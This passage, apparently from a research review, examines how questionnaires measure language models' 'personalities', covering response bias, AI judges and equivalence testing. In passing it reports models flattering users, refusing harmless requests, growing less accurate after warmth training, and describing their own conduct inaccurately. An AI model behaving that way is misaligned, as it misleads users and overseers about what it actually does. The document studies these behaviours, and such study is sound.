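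The bias share is a ratio, so it can be high either because models are very biased or because they hardly differ on the trait. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.60 for people's trait levels and 0.19 for their biases, the share is about 0.09. If a panel of models had the same spread of bias but a standard deviation of only 0.08 on the trait, its share would be about 0.85.

This may be close to the truth for the ten proprietary models in the study, though ten are too few to be sure. Their bias was about the same as the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly double on openness and extraversion. Yet their ordinary and reverse-keyed averages still correlated positively, though less strongly than in the open models. If their bias varied only about as much as people's, the positive correlation means they differed far less than people do on the traits themselves.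 Meyer and colleagues add that random noise inflates the estimate for an individual person, and that proprietary models look consistently more biased when compared with the average person.

The results mostly reflect the other 46 models, which are open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). About half have 7.5 billion or fewer. Larger open models were slightly less biased, with correlations between size and bias of −0.14 to −0.25, none statistically significant. A study of 46 models would miss a true correlation of −0.25 more often than not, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that size makes no difference. The figure of 81–90% describes a panel of mostly small models and may be too high for the assistants that most people use.

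### Nine models with recognisable answers

Shao and colleagues tested only nine models, but tested each one ten times, five in Chinese and five in English. Each run had 157 items from seven questionnaires, which makes 14,130 questions in total before retries. This produced up to 90 scores for each of the 20 dimensions. The models differed by more than the run-to-run variation on 19 dimensions, and on 18 according to a second test that uses only the ranking of the scores.

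The models differed most on social dominance and opposition to equality, and Kimi-K2 scored highest on both. Models from the same developer did not always have similar profiles. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost indistinguishable, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and its smaller version, Flash-Lite, differed widely.

The profiles were distinctive enough to identify a model. Shao and colleagues trained a computer program on four of the five rounds of testing, then used it to identify which model gave each set of answers in the fifth. It was right 81–83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When they trained it on answers in one language and tested it on the other, it was still right up to 78% of the time.

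But a stable response bias would also make a model recognisable. Shao and colleagues did not separate this bias from the traits, and they used the 50-item test, whose emotional stability scale is unbalanced. They describe their results as patterns of response, not as human personalities.

The program identified the correct model 67–78% of the time from its unanswered items alone. All nine models left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese (17.16% against 9.48% overall). Kimi-K2 left 34.06% unanswered in English and 6.45% in Chinese. Besides extraversion, models most often declined items about emotional stability and loyalty to a group.

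The instructions partly created this pattern. The prompt told models to answer "N/A" if an item had no stable equivalent for an AI, but the retry rule described earlier treated that answer as a failure and repeated the question. The rates therefore depend both on how persistently a model follows instructions and on which items it considers applicable to itself.

### Claims about inner experience

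Plisiecki and colleagues used more questionnaires than any other study in this group. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, anxiety, empathy, mindfulness, religion and political attitudes. For each questionnaire, they reduced each model's answers to one number, a weighted sum chosen to reflect one main way the models' answers differed. These numbers are not the trait scores psychologists would normally calculate.

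The result was a table with 50 rows and 45 columns. The researchers analysed it with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns that captures the most variance. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for only 12.0%. Since each column has a variance of 1, the first component captures as much variance as about 21 columns (0.471 × 45). Of the 45 questionnaires, 32 had a correlation with it above 0.5 or below −0.5.

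To find out what the component represents, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 items on six properties without seeing the models' answers. When the researchers considered all six properties together, two mattered. Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner life, such as feelings, sensations and inner speech, and less with items that would make a person look good. The researchers call the component the "Pinocchio dimension". GPT-5.4-Pro scored lowest (−10.34) and Cohere's small Command R7B highest (8.05). Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (−7.54) were also far apart.

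This interpretation is only partly successful. The six ratings together explained 22.1% of the differences in how strongly items were related to the component. Some individual items also seem to contradict the interpretation. High-scoring models tended to agree, as expected, that their emotions feel overwhelming when they are upset, but they gave lower answers to "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit".

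The answer scale of one questionnaire may explain this. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations, including the one about criticism, come from the BIS/BAS scales, which normally use 1 for "very true for me" and 4 for "very false for me". If the researchers kept that order, a low answer means agreement, and the high-scoring models were agreeing that criticism hurts them. The items would then support the interpretation and count against the idea that these models simply prefer high numbers. They would not count against a general tendency to agree, which the study did not separate from the component.

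One of the 45 questionnaires, the Gavagai scale, is close to the empty scale proposed earlier. Its eight items are about a deliberately meaningless subject. The main factor in the models' answers accounted for 27.9% of the variance in these items, almost the same as for a questionnaire on belief in conspiracies (28.3%) and more than for a well-known self-esteem scale (19.0%). The comparison is rough because the scales differ in length and number of factors, but it suggests that models can give coherent-looking answers to questions about a meaningless subject.

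Having an inner life seems a good candidate for a trait that nearly all people share but models differ on. Almost any adult would say that they sometimes feel sad, while some models would say so and others would deny it. When Plisiecki and colleagues asked models to answer as a typical human, the typical variance of an item across models fell by about 61%, and the share of missing answers fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. This shows that models largely agree about what a typical person would say. It does not show that people agree with one another, which the study did not test.

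Most of the items would not settle the question even if people answered them, because people differ a great deal in how overwhelming their emotions are. An answer of "almost never" from a person suggests an even temper, but from a model it may be a denial of having emotions at all. A proper test would give people and models simple statements such as "I sometimes feel sad", along with items about how strong or frequent the feelings are. If nearly all people agreed with the simple statements but models were divided, models would differ on something that people share.

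### How the four results fit together

| Study | Panel | What the main result compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zierahn and colleagues | 244 models from 49 families | Variation between models with all variation in scores | 3% lies between models |
| Meyer and colleagues | 56 models, 46 of them open | Response bias with trait differences between models | 81–90% is response bias |
| Shao and colleagues | 9 models from major developers | Gaps between models with variation between runs | Significant on 19 of 20 dimensions |
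| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 models | One component with all variation between models in 45 questionnaire summaries | 47.1% lies on the component |

The first and third results could come from the same data. In a hypothetical panel of models, the answers to a ten-item scale have a total variance of 1.00. Of this, 0.03 comes from differences between models, 0.92 from some items getting higher answers than others in every model, and 0.05 from differences between runs. Models therefore account for 3% of all the variation in answers.

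Now the researcher averages the ten items into one score per run. Since every model answers the same ten items, differences between items no longer add to the variance, and averaging reduces the variance between runs to 0.005. Models now account for 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.005), or about 86% of the variance, even though the models themselves haven't changed. The effect size that Shao and colleagues used likewise compares differences between models only with the leftover variation between runs, and leaves out the effects of language.

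Differences between the models in this invented panel would also be highly significant. Two models would typically be about a quarter of a point apart on a five-point scale. With ten runs per model, that is nearly eight times the standard error, so even nine models would be enough to detect the differences. A significance test does not show whether a quarter of a point matters.

Plisiecki and colleagues considered only variation between models, so their figure of 47.1% has yet another base. In the invented panel, a component that accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models would account for about 1.4% of all the variation in answers.

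The choice of models matters as much as the arithmetic. Most of Meyer's models had trait estimates close to the midpoint of the scale, as we would expect if their answers depended little on the items. Shao's nine models were mostly well above the midpoint on the desirable traits. Both panels could show little variation in agreeableness, Meyer's because many models' answers would depend little on the question, and Shao's because nearly all the models would give the same favourable answer.

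The teams also treated a model's denial of human experience differently. A model that claims to have no feelings may reject both "I get stressed easily" and "I am relaxed most of the time". Meyer's analysis counts this as a response bias, even though the model paid attention to the content. In Shao's study, the model could answer "N/A", which would remove the item from its score. In Plisiecki's, rejecting both statements would help to place the model at the low end of the main component. The three seemingly separate findings may therefore partly reflect the same behaviour.

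This cannot fully explain Meyer's result, because the bias also appeared in choices between gambles, which are not statements about feelings. Researchers could measure how much it explains by calculating the bias separately for items about inner life and items about conduct that a model can show, such as checking details. If denial is the main cause, models should reject both the ordinary and the reverse-keyed items about inner life, but not both kinds of item about conduct.

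### What it means when models score alike

The share of variation that lies between models can be small because the variation within each model is large, so researchers should also report the spread of the models' averages in points on the scale. If that spread is also small, there are several possible reasons.

The models may really be alike. Developers train their assistants towards similar goals, and Zierahn and colleagues found that tuning moved models in the same general direction. This explanation is convincing only if the questionnaire can detect real differences. In Okada's experiment, the scores largely recovered the different profiles that the models were playing. This is only partial evidence that the questionnaire can do so, since a description of a very shy person makes the right answers rather obvious.

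Alternatively, the models may have reached the top of the scale. Two models that choose "Very Accurate" for every statement about kindness get the same score, even if one is much kinder in difficult conversations. Harder items would help, as would making models choose between two attractive statements. Okada and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which such forced choices distinguished models better than rating scales did, which suggests that rating scales hide some differences.

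Missing answers can also hide differences between models. Suppose two models give the same answers about work and politeness but would disagree about feelings. If one declines every item about feelings and the researcher averages the rest, the difference between them shrinks or disappears. Comparing the models only on items that both answered does not solve this, because those are the items on which they agree. The researcher needs to report the unanswered items as a separate result.

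Finally, the test may not be measuring the trait. On a balanced scale, models that ignore the content of the items all score near the midpoint, however different their biases are, so a panel of them would look uniform and moderate in temperament. Researchers can check for this in a few minutes by correlating raw answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items in the data they already have. A strongly positive correlation is a warning that the similar scores may provide very little information about the trait.

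## Whether scores predict what models do, and tests built for models

A model's score on a trait that does not distinguish people might still be meaningful if it predicts what the model does. Suppose models that score 3 on a caution scale refuse about 10% of ambiguous requests, and models that score 4 refuse about 20%. The scores could then help someone choose a model. In the research so far, scores correlate well with behavior when researchers tell a model which personality to play, but poorly or not at all when they compare models as their developers released them.

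### Models that play many people

The best evidence linking scores to behavior comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who collected more than half a million answers to Big Five items from 18 models. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) presents their research as a validated way to test chatbots. As summarized in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the scores of the largest instruction-tuned models correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established measures of the same traits. When a prompt described a personality, the text the models then wrote also changed in the expected direction.

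The variation in this research came from persona prompts, which tell a model to respond as someone with a particular personality. A model that plays a shy person and then an outgoing one will produce very different scores, and its writing will probably change too. A simple calculation shows how much of a correlation this can create:

questionnaire score = model's usual self-description + persona

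rating of its writing = model's usual way of writing + persona

Suppose the persona part has a standard deviation of 3 points, the two "usual" parts have a standard deviation of 1 each, and all three are uncorrelated. Across all models and personas, the correlation between scores and writing is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90. Without the personas, it is zero. A questionnaire could therefore do very well on this test without providing any information about how a model writes when it has no assigned persona.

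The test still shows that the questionnaire can detect a difference when there is one, and that a model given a personality description expresses that personality in its writing as well as in its questionnaire answers. The second finding is useful to a company that wants its chatbot to sound patient. The test is also a kind of experiment, since the researcher changes the model's role and checks whether the scores change too, but it validates the questionnaire only as a measure of that role.

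Even when a model is playing a role, its scores may not predict what it does in harder tasks. In Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García warns that a chatbot may describe itself as agreeable in a questionnaire and still act aggressively when given real work under the same prompts. Staying friendly with a customer who is rude and wrong would test agreeableness better than writing a friendly post, which requires little more than friendly words.

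Comparing average levels does not show whether scores predict behavior either. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a study in which Körner, Osterholz and Egloff compared the self-descriptions of seven models, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, with those of 70 people. The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did, and the texts they generated also had characteristic personality traits. If all seven models call themselves agreeable and also write agreeably, their training may have encouraged both. Scores would predict writing only if the models that scored higher on agreeableness also wrote more agreeably than the others. With seven models, the correlation between scores and writing would need to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

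### Writing a questionnaire for models

A human questionnaire could fail to predict a model's behaviour for at least two reasons. Models' descriptions of themselves may be uninformative, or human traits such as extraversion may be the wrong ones to ask them about. Juan Manuel Contreras, who reads the earlier research as mostly showing such a failure, tried to separate these explanations by writing a questionnaire about things that AI assistants do. If self-descriptions still failed to predict behaviour, the use of human traits could not be the whole cause.

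He began with 12 tendencies that other researchers had found to vary between models, such as agreeing with users too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail. For each tendency he wrote 20 statements, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and about half of them were reverse-keyed. He also wrote five short scenarios per tendency, each with four possible responses. He tested 25 models from 17 developers, all available in early 2026.

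The statements describe conduct rather than feelings, so they can be used with models that deny having feelings. They also avoid "always" and "never", because such words lead all models to give the same answer. For the same reason, no statement asks a model to admit to doing something "unnecessarily". These rules are sensible for a questionnaire meant to distinguish models, but they exclude from the start some of what models have in common.

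Contreras then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together from model to model. Each group is a candidate trait dimension, and an item's loading shows how strongly it belongs to the group. He kept an item if its loading was at least 0.40 on one dimension and below 0.30 on all the others. Of the 240 statements, 100 passed, and they formed five dimensions:

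- Responsiveness (29 items): adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference (26 items): staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- Verbosity (19 items): adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help.
- Guardedness (16 items): refusing ambiguous requests and being cautious.
- Boldness (10 items): giving original, confident and opinionated answers.

The choice of five dimensions was partly a matter of judgement. The method Contreras had named in advance suggested 19, many of them small and probably due to quirks of the items. He instead compared solutions with five to nine dimensions and chose the one easiest to interpret and reproduce. Responsiveness draws on 11 of the original 12 tendencies, so it may be closer to a general picture of a good assistant than to a specific disposition.

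### How well the dimensions held up

By the usual internal checks, the questionnaire did very well. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.930 and 0.974. Contreras had found the dimensions in the first 15 runs of each model, and nearly the same ones appeared in the other 15. To compare the two sets he used Tucker's congruence coefficient:

congruence = sum of (loading in first set × loading in second set) / √(sum of squared loadings in first set × sum of squared loadings in second set)

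The coefficient is 1 when the loadings in one set are proportional to those in the other, and researchers conventionally treat two dimensions as equivalent if it is at least 0.95. All five reached at least 0.957.

However, both halves came from the same 25 models. If a model answers consistently, its second 15 runs will resemble its first 15, so the high congruence is largely another sign of consistency and only weak evidence that a different set of 25 models would produce the same dimensions.

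A better check was to leave out one developer at a time. In 13 of the 17 repetitions, every dimension had a congruence of at least 0.90. But without OpenAI's four models, the congruence of verbosity fell to 0.611. The lowest congruence was 0.806 without Anthropic's models and 0.839 without Google's.

A few related models can create a dimension by themselves. Suppose long answers and disclaimers are unrelated among 21 models, with a standard deviation of 1 point for each. Four more models come from one developer and score 2 points higher on both, on average, with the same spread. Across all 25 models, the two tendencies correlate at about 0.35. A researcher might conclude that the two belong to one trait, when they correlate only because one developer trained its models to produce both.

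The five dimensions also account for only 31.2% of the variation in answers to the 240 statements. Contreras used the second half of the runs to test how well five dimensions could reproduce the relations among the 100 selected items. The fit index was only 0.646, where 1 is a perfect fit. He therefore relies on the congruence figures. That is reasonable for showing that the groups of items recur in this panel, but the poor fit suggests that the real pattern of self-description is more complicated.

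The boldness and verbosity scales kept few reverse-keyed items, so response bias may make them look more coherent than they are. The gap between ordinary and reverse-keyed items was at most 0.22 points on any final scale, much smaller than the 0.635 points on the extraversion scale of a human questionnaire that Contreras gave to the same models. But this gap is a limited check on scales with only a few reverse-keyed items.

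### Comparing self-descriptions with conduct

To find out how the models behave, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, four for each dimension. One asked for restaurant recommendations in a way that invited strong opinions without requiring them. Each model responded to each request five times, which produced 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these on all five dimensions. Three AI judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each rated all the responses except those from its own developer's models.

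The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Dimension | Self-description and human ratings | Self-description and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

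People and AI judges saw some of the same differences between models, but the models' self-descriptions mostly did not match them. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, by 0.32 standard deviations, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

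Low correlations can also result from noisy ratings. People rated only about 12 responses per model, and their ratings of the same response often disagreed. Contreras estimated the reliability of the models' average human ratings by repeatedly dividing the ratings into two halves. It was highest for guardedness, at 0.62. The guardedness questionnaire had a reliability of 0.975 over repeated runs. Even if self-description and conduct matched perfectly, the expected correlation would therefore be:

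√(0.975 × 0.62) = 0.78

For guardedness, the observed correlation was −0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.16. Dividing the upper limit by 0.78 gives about 0.2, so noise in the ratings cannot plausibly be hiding a strong relationship.

The results for the other dimensions are less certain. For boldness, the interval runs from −0.33 to 0.47, and the ratings could show a correlation of at most about 0.70, so the true correlation could be as high as about 0.67. The same is true for responsiveness. The average is only 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18, so self-descriptions are unlikely to do moderately well on all five dimensions, though they could still do so on one or two.

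Verbosity is the best candidate. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of the maximum that the ratings allow, though its interval also includes zero. According to Contreras, confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models, twice as many as he had. More reliable ratings would also help. Making the human ratings of verbosity as reliable as those of guardedness would take about 3.6 times as many ratings, assuming the additional ones were of similar quality.

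Contreras also counted features of the responses, a measure that doesn't depend on raters. Models that described themselves as verbose wrote barely more words (a correlation of 0.12), but were somewhat more likely to offer further help (0.35). Models that described themselves as responsive did not use noticeably more headings, lists and similar formatting (0.09).

His count of refusal phrases is harder to interpret. Models that called themselves guarded tended to use more of these phrases (a correlation of 0.39, with an interval that just includes zero), the closest match between any self-description and a count. But models that people rated as more guarded tended to use fewer (−0.42), so Contreras set the measure aside. The phrases may occur in responses that go on to help, or people may recognise caution by something else. Even a simple count needs validation before it is used to judge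 other measures.

### Why self-descriptions might not match

Contreras's preferred explanation is that training shapes models' self-descriptions separately from their behavior. A developer can reward a model for describing itself as careful and helpful without requiring its answers to be careful. This would explain why the self-descriptions are so consistent. It also fits the verbosity results, since training probably puts less pressure on a model to call itself brief than to call itself careful.

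The question format could also explain part of the gap. Contreras changed what the items were about but kept the five-point scale of a human questionnaire. When the same models instead described themselves by choosing between concrete responses to a scenario, their ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the matching statements, with an average correlation of −0.067. His paper also cites earlier research in which the model Mixtral-8x7B scored 2 out of 5 on extraversion in a questionnaire but 5 out of 5 in a scenario.

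Twenty requests may also be too few. A model that refuses far too often could behave normally when someone asks where to eat, so raters could miss its caution. Contreras checked whether self-descriptions predicted behaviour better on the four requests written for each dimension. They did not, with an average correlation of 0.01, but he considers these subsets too small to be conclusive.

A more direct test would be to show a model, say, 100 borderline requests, ask which ones it would refuse, and then make each request in a new conversation. If the model predicts 30 refusals and refuses 30 requests, about nine requests would be on both lists by chance. If 25 are on both, the model's predictions contain real information about its behavior.

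This design needs no differences between people or between models, because the variation comes from the requests. It could therefore validate the self-descriptions of a single model. It would also show whether models are bad only at describing themselves in general terms or bad at predicting their own behaviour at all. However, a model could perform well by predicting what any typical assistant would refuse, so the researcher should check whether its predictions fit its own refusals better than they fit other models' refusals.

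### Scoring conduct directly

If self-descriptions are unreliable, researchers can score what models write instead. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) introduces software that does this with AI annotators. It was built partly because observers had complained that an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick gave long answers full of emojis on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. A Big Five questionnaire has no item about emojis, and a developer may not notice such a habit unless somebody measures it.

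The testing company Artificial Analysis has added a benchmark called AA-PersonalityBench to its standard evaluations. According to the company's *AI Model Evaluations*, the benchmark covers how models communicate, not whether they are correct. A judge scores models on 30 traits, which the company combines into eight indexes, and the benchmark also measures 21 other characteristics. Because the test material is private, developers cannot easily train their models on it, but outside researchers also cannot easily check whether a trait persists when the prompts change.

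Traits combined into an index may not belong together, in which case the ranking of models can depend on how the traits are weighted. Suppose an index consists of friendliness and humour. One model scores 90 on friendliness and 30 on humour, and another scores 60 on both. With equal weights, the models tie at 60. If friendliness counts twice as much as humour, the first model leads by 70 to 60. The weights matter much less when traits are strongly correlated, because a model that is high on one is usually high on the other. An index of unrelated traits can still be a convenient summary, but its ranking depends on what its designer considers important.

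Separating style from correctness can also be misleading. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write more warmly, then tested them on tasks where errors could have serious consequences. The warmer models' error rates were about 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and their performance suffered most when users expressed vulnerability. A user who picked a warm model from a table of communication styles might not expect it to be wrong more often.

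Ibrahim and colleagues changed the models' warmth themselves, so their experiment gives evidence that warmth caused the additional errors. If warmer models made more errors in a comparison of released models, the reason might instead be size, data or one of the many other ways those models differ. The result does not mean that every warm model is inaccurate, since a developer could train for warmth and accuracy together. But it links a trait of style to conduct that matters, and the experiment required no information about whether people differ in warmth.

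### The errors of AI judges

Tests that score conduct usually need AI judges, because people cannot read tens of thousands of conversations. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used an AI judge to score ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The judge applied 809 criteria for behaviour that is good or bad for users, such as whether a model supports the user's own learning. Human experts reviewed some of the judge's decisions, and a majority of the experts agreed with the judge on 83.3% of those.

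Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report a kappa of 0.667, meaning the judge achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance agreement. This is useful, but the judge still disagreed in one case out of six. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of about 50%.

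If the experts were always right and the judge made the same proportion of errors in both directions for every model, its errors would make models look more alike:

observed difference = true difference × (1 − 2 × error rate)

An error rate of one in six would make a true difference of 24 points appear as 16. The ten models were 15.9 points apart in how often they showed desirable behaviour, so their real differences could be larger. Such errors make scores less extreme but, with enough conversations, do not usually change the order of the models.

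A judge's errors are worse when they differ between models. Suppose two models both behave well in 80% of conversations. If the judge misclassifies 10% of the first model's conversations and 25% of the second's, the first will score 74% and the second 65%. Testing more conversations would make this false difference look more certain. An overall agreement rate doesn't show how the judge's errors differ between models, so researchers should report its agreement with human experts separately for each model.

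Contreras's data show signs of such distortions. The AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a response, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. People apparently care more about whether the extra words are useful. A model that writes long answers for good reasons would therefore get higher verbosity ratings from an AI judge than from its users.

On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions agreed much better with the AI judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). Differences in length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain this result. Perhaps similar training gave the models and judges a similar standard for how a good assistant sounds. If so, a researcher who tested the questionnaire only against AI judges would wrongly consider it valid, and adding more judges with the same standard would not reveal the mistake.

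The evidence for this shared idea is suggestive at best. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but Contreras compared five dimensions and did not correct for multiple comparisons. He also tested whether one common trait could account for all three sets of scores. If it did, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, about 0.3. The observed 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models the difference could be due to chance.

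AI judges may be good enough for traits that are easy to recognise. The three judges agreed well with one another on guardedness, and their average agreed with people better on that trait than on any other dimension. They agreed least on deference, where it is often unclear whether a model is respecting the user's wishes or failing to give advice. A single figure for an AI judge's quality is therefore not very informative for a benchmark with 30 different traits.

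### Traits on which all models agree

Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so it tends to discard items they all answer alike. Four of Contreras's 240 statements received almost the same average answer from every model, within half a point on the five-point scale. He kept them at first to avoid biasing the analysis, but all four dropped out because of low loadings. Dropping them is right for a questionnaire that ranks models, but they might have been the most informative items for a user who wants to know what to expect from any model.

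Even when a shared position survives the selection, the way scores are charted can hide it. All 25 models scored between 1.01 and 1.98 on deference, so they all rejected a deferential description of themselves. The scale was still the most internally consistent of the five, because the models differed reliably in how strongly they rejected that description. Contreras's charts show scores relative to the panel's average, so a model that scored 1.9 looks highly deferential even though it disagreed with most of the statements.

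Tests with fixed criteria are better at detecting weaknesses that many models share. In the ImpactBench conversations, the models did worst on learning and skill development, avoiding undesirable behaviour only 16.3% of the time. If every model faced the same number of tests, at least seven of the ten failed more than half of them, because four models with success rates of 50% would alone raise the average to 20%. A method that looked only for differences between models could easily have missed this weakness, as it could miss the flattery in the earlier example.

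Someone has to choose fixed criteria, and people may disagree about them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues took theirs from experts and existing benchmarks, and their rankings still changed with the weighting and the supposed age of the user. But their criteria can stay the same when the panel changes. If the share of conversations that meet a criterion rose by 20 percentage points for every model, scores relative to the panel would not show the improvement.

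The designers of a questionnaire or benchmark for models could use the items that separate models to compare them, and keep the items that all models answer alike in a second list, with the raw average for each. Giving the second list to every new model would let them detect when a model answers one of those items differently from all its predecessors, which would make the item informative.

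## How null results are tested, reported and used

Several of the results above are null results, meaning that researchers looked for a difference or a relation and did not find one. Contreras found almost no relation between models' self-descriptions and their conduct, and Sun and Wang found almost no average difference between Chinese and English prompts. A null result can mean that no effect exists or that the study was too weak to detect one. Statistical methods can help tell these apart, but researchers who test language models seldom use them.

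### Why "not significant" does not mean "no difference"

A significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if there were no difference. Few results would be surprising in a small study, so "not significant" is a likely outcome whether or not a difference exists. Sühr and colleagues describe a hypothetical study that asks whether models' personality profiles match people's and finds no significant difference between the averages. A researcher could get that result just by testing very few models. Sühr and colleagues object that such a study has little risk of producing a clearly negative result, even if models have no personality.

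A confidence interval is more informative because it shows which values the data leave open. If a researcher finds a correlation of exactly zero across n models, the 95% interval is:

± tanh(1.96 / √(n − 3))

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps the result below 1.

| Number of models | 95% interval around a correlation of zero |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.63 to 0.63 |
| 25 | −0.40 to 0.40 |
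| 56 | −0.26 to 0.26 |
| 244 | −0.13 to 0.13 |

A correlation of zero across ten models is compatible with a strong relation in either direction, while across 244 models only weak relations remain plausible. But the formula assumes that the models are independent, and the 244 models that Zierahn and colleagues tested came from 49 families. If all the models in a family behaved identically, the panel would be equivalent to 49 independent models and the interval would be ±0.28. The effective number of independent models is probably between 49 and 244.

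Unreliable measures make a null result even less conclusive. If a questionnaire and a measure of behaviour both have a reliability of 0.3, an observed correlation of 0.13 could reflect a true one of about 0.4, however large the panel.

A panel of nearly identical models is of little use for finding correlations. But Krajcsi points out that an average is easier to test when respondents differ little, so researchers can use such a panel to test quite precisely whether the models' average differs from a fixed value, such as the midpoint of the scale.

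### Setting a limit in advance

To show that a difference is negligible, a researcher must first set the smallest difference that would matter, before seeing the data. This gives the upper and lower limits for an equivalence test, which usually consists of two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference is below the upper limit, and the other tests whether it is above the lower limit. If both succeed at the 5% level, the two groups are equivalent within those limits. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, explains that this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference fits between the limits. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

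Suppose two versions of a model differ by 0.05 points on a five-point caution scale, with a standard error of 0.04. The 90% interval is 0.05 ± 1.645 × 0.04, or −0.02 to 0.12. It fits inside limits of ±0.2 but not inside ±0.1. The table shows how the result changes with the standard error if the difference stays at 0.05.

| Difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within ±0.1? | Equivalent within ±0.2? |
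|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.12 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.28 to 0.38 | No | No | No |

In the first row, the difference between the versions is statistically significant but too small to matter. This happens easily with language models because researchers can collect so many answers. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, used more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make a trivial effect significant. The null result in the last row is inconclusive.

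The limit needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a limit of 5 percentage points for eight high-scoring models because the gap between them and the next group was 30 to 48 points. It also included limits of 3 and 7 points, so readers who disagree with the choice can see whether it affects the result.

A limit for a trait score is harder to justify. In an earlier example, one more point on a caution scale was associated with a refusal rate about 10 percentage points higher. If that relation were real, a limit of 0.2 points would correspond to a difference of about two percentage points in the refusal rate, and a company could decide whether that matters. For most trait scores, nobody has established such a relation, so a limit in points is partly arbitrary.

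A researcher who did not fix a limit in advance can still report the narrowest one that the data would pass, which in the example is 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.04, or about 0.12. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and does not treat them as proof of equivalence. This distinction matters because a researcher who chooses the limit after seeing the data can always find one that fits. One of the paper's bounds was as wide as ±0.427, and the paper classes that result as inconclusive.

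Showing equivalence often takes more data than researchers expect. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives an example in which it takes about 12 training runs per method to show that two training methods perform within 0.01 of each other, even if the methods are identical. Some published comparisons use two or three runs.

Even a successful equivalence test shows equivalence only on the quantity tested. Singh compared two compressed versions of the same model, which store its parameters less precisely to save memory. Their accuracy on 1,000 maths questions differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but on about 18% of the questions one version was right and the other was wrong. Similarly, two models could have the same extraversion score even if one was more willing to start conversations and the other was more willing to lead a group.

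Bayes factors are the main alternative to equivalence tests. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, here that there is no difference and that there is one. The second hypothesis has to specify how large the difference is likely to be. In the earlier example, the difference was 0.05 with a standard error of 0.04. If the alternative is a bell curve of possible differences centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the data are about 2.4 times as probable under no difference. A common rule of thumb treats any factor below 3 as weak evidence. If the standard deviation is a full point, the factor rises to about 11, because the alternative now puts more probability on differences much larger than the one observed. The researcher no longer needs an equivalence limit but has to defend a guess about the size of the effect, and should fix that guess in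 advance too.

### Repeated runs are not more models

A researcher can make almost any null result look precise by running the same models again and again. Suppose two groups of five models differ by 0.05 points on average. The models within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, repeated runs of one model have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the researcher runs every model 100 times. The correct standard error of the difference is:

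√(2 × (0.3² / 5 + 0.2² / 500)) = 0.19

Allowing for the small number of models, the 90% interval is about −0.30 to 0.40. If the researcher treats the 500 runs in each group as 500 independent respondents, the standard error falls to 0.023 and the interval narrows to 0.01 to 0.09. The groups then appear equivalent within ±0.1, although the study can't rule out a difference of 0.3. Even a million runs per model would barely change the correct interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only five models in each group.

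Lin calls this error pseudoreplication and recommends defining the unit of analysis before the experiment. The right unit depends on the claim. Repeated runs and different translations are useful for testing whether one model answers differently in Chinese and English, but a claim about Chinese and American models in general requires more models.

### How many null results go missing

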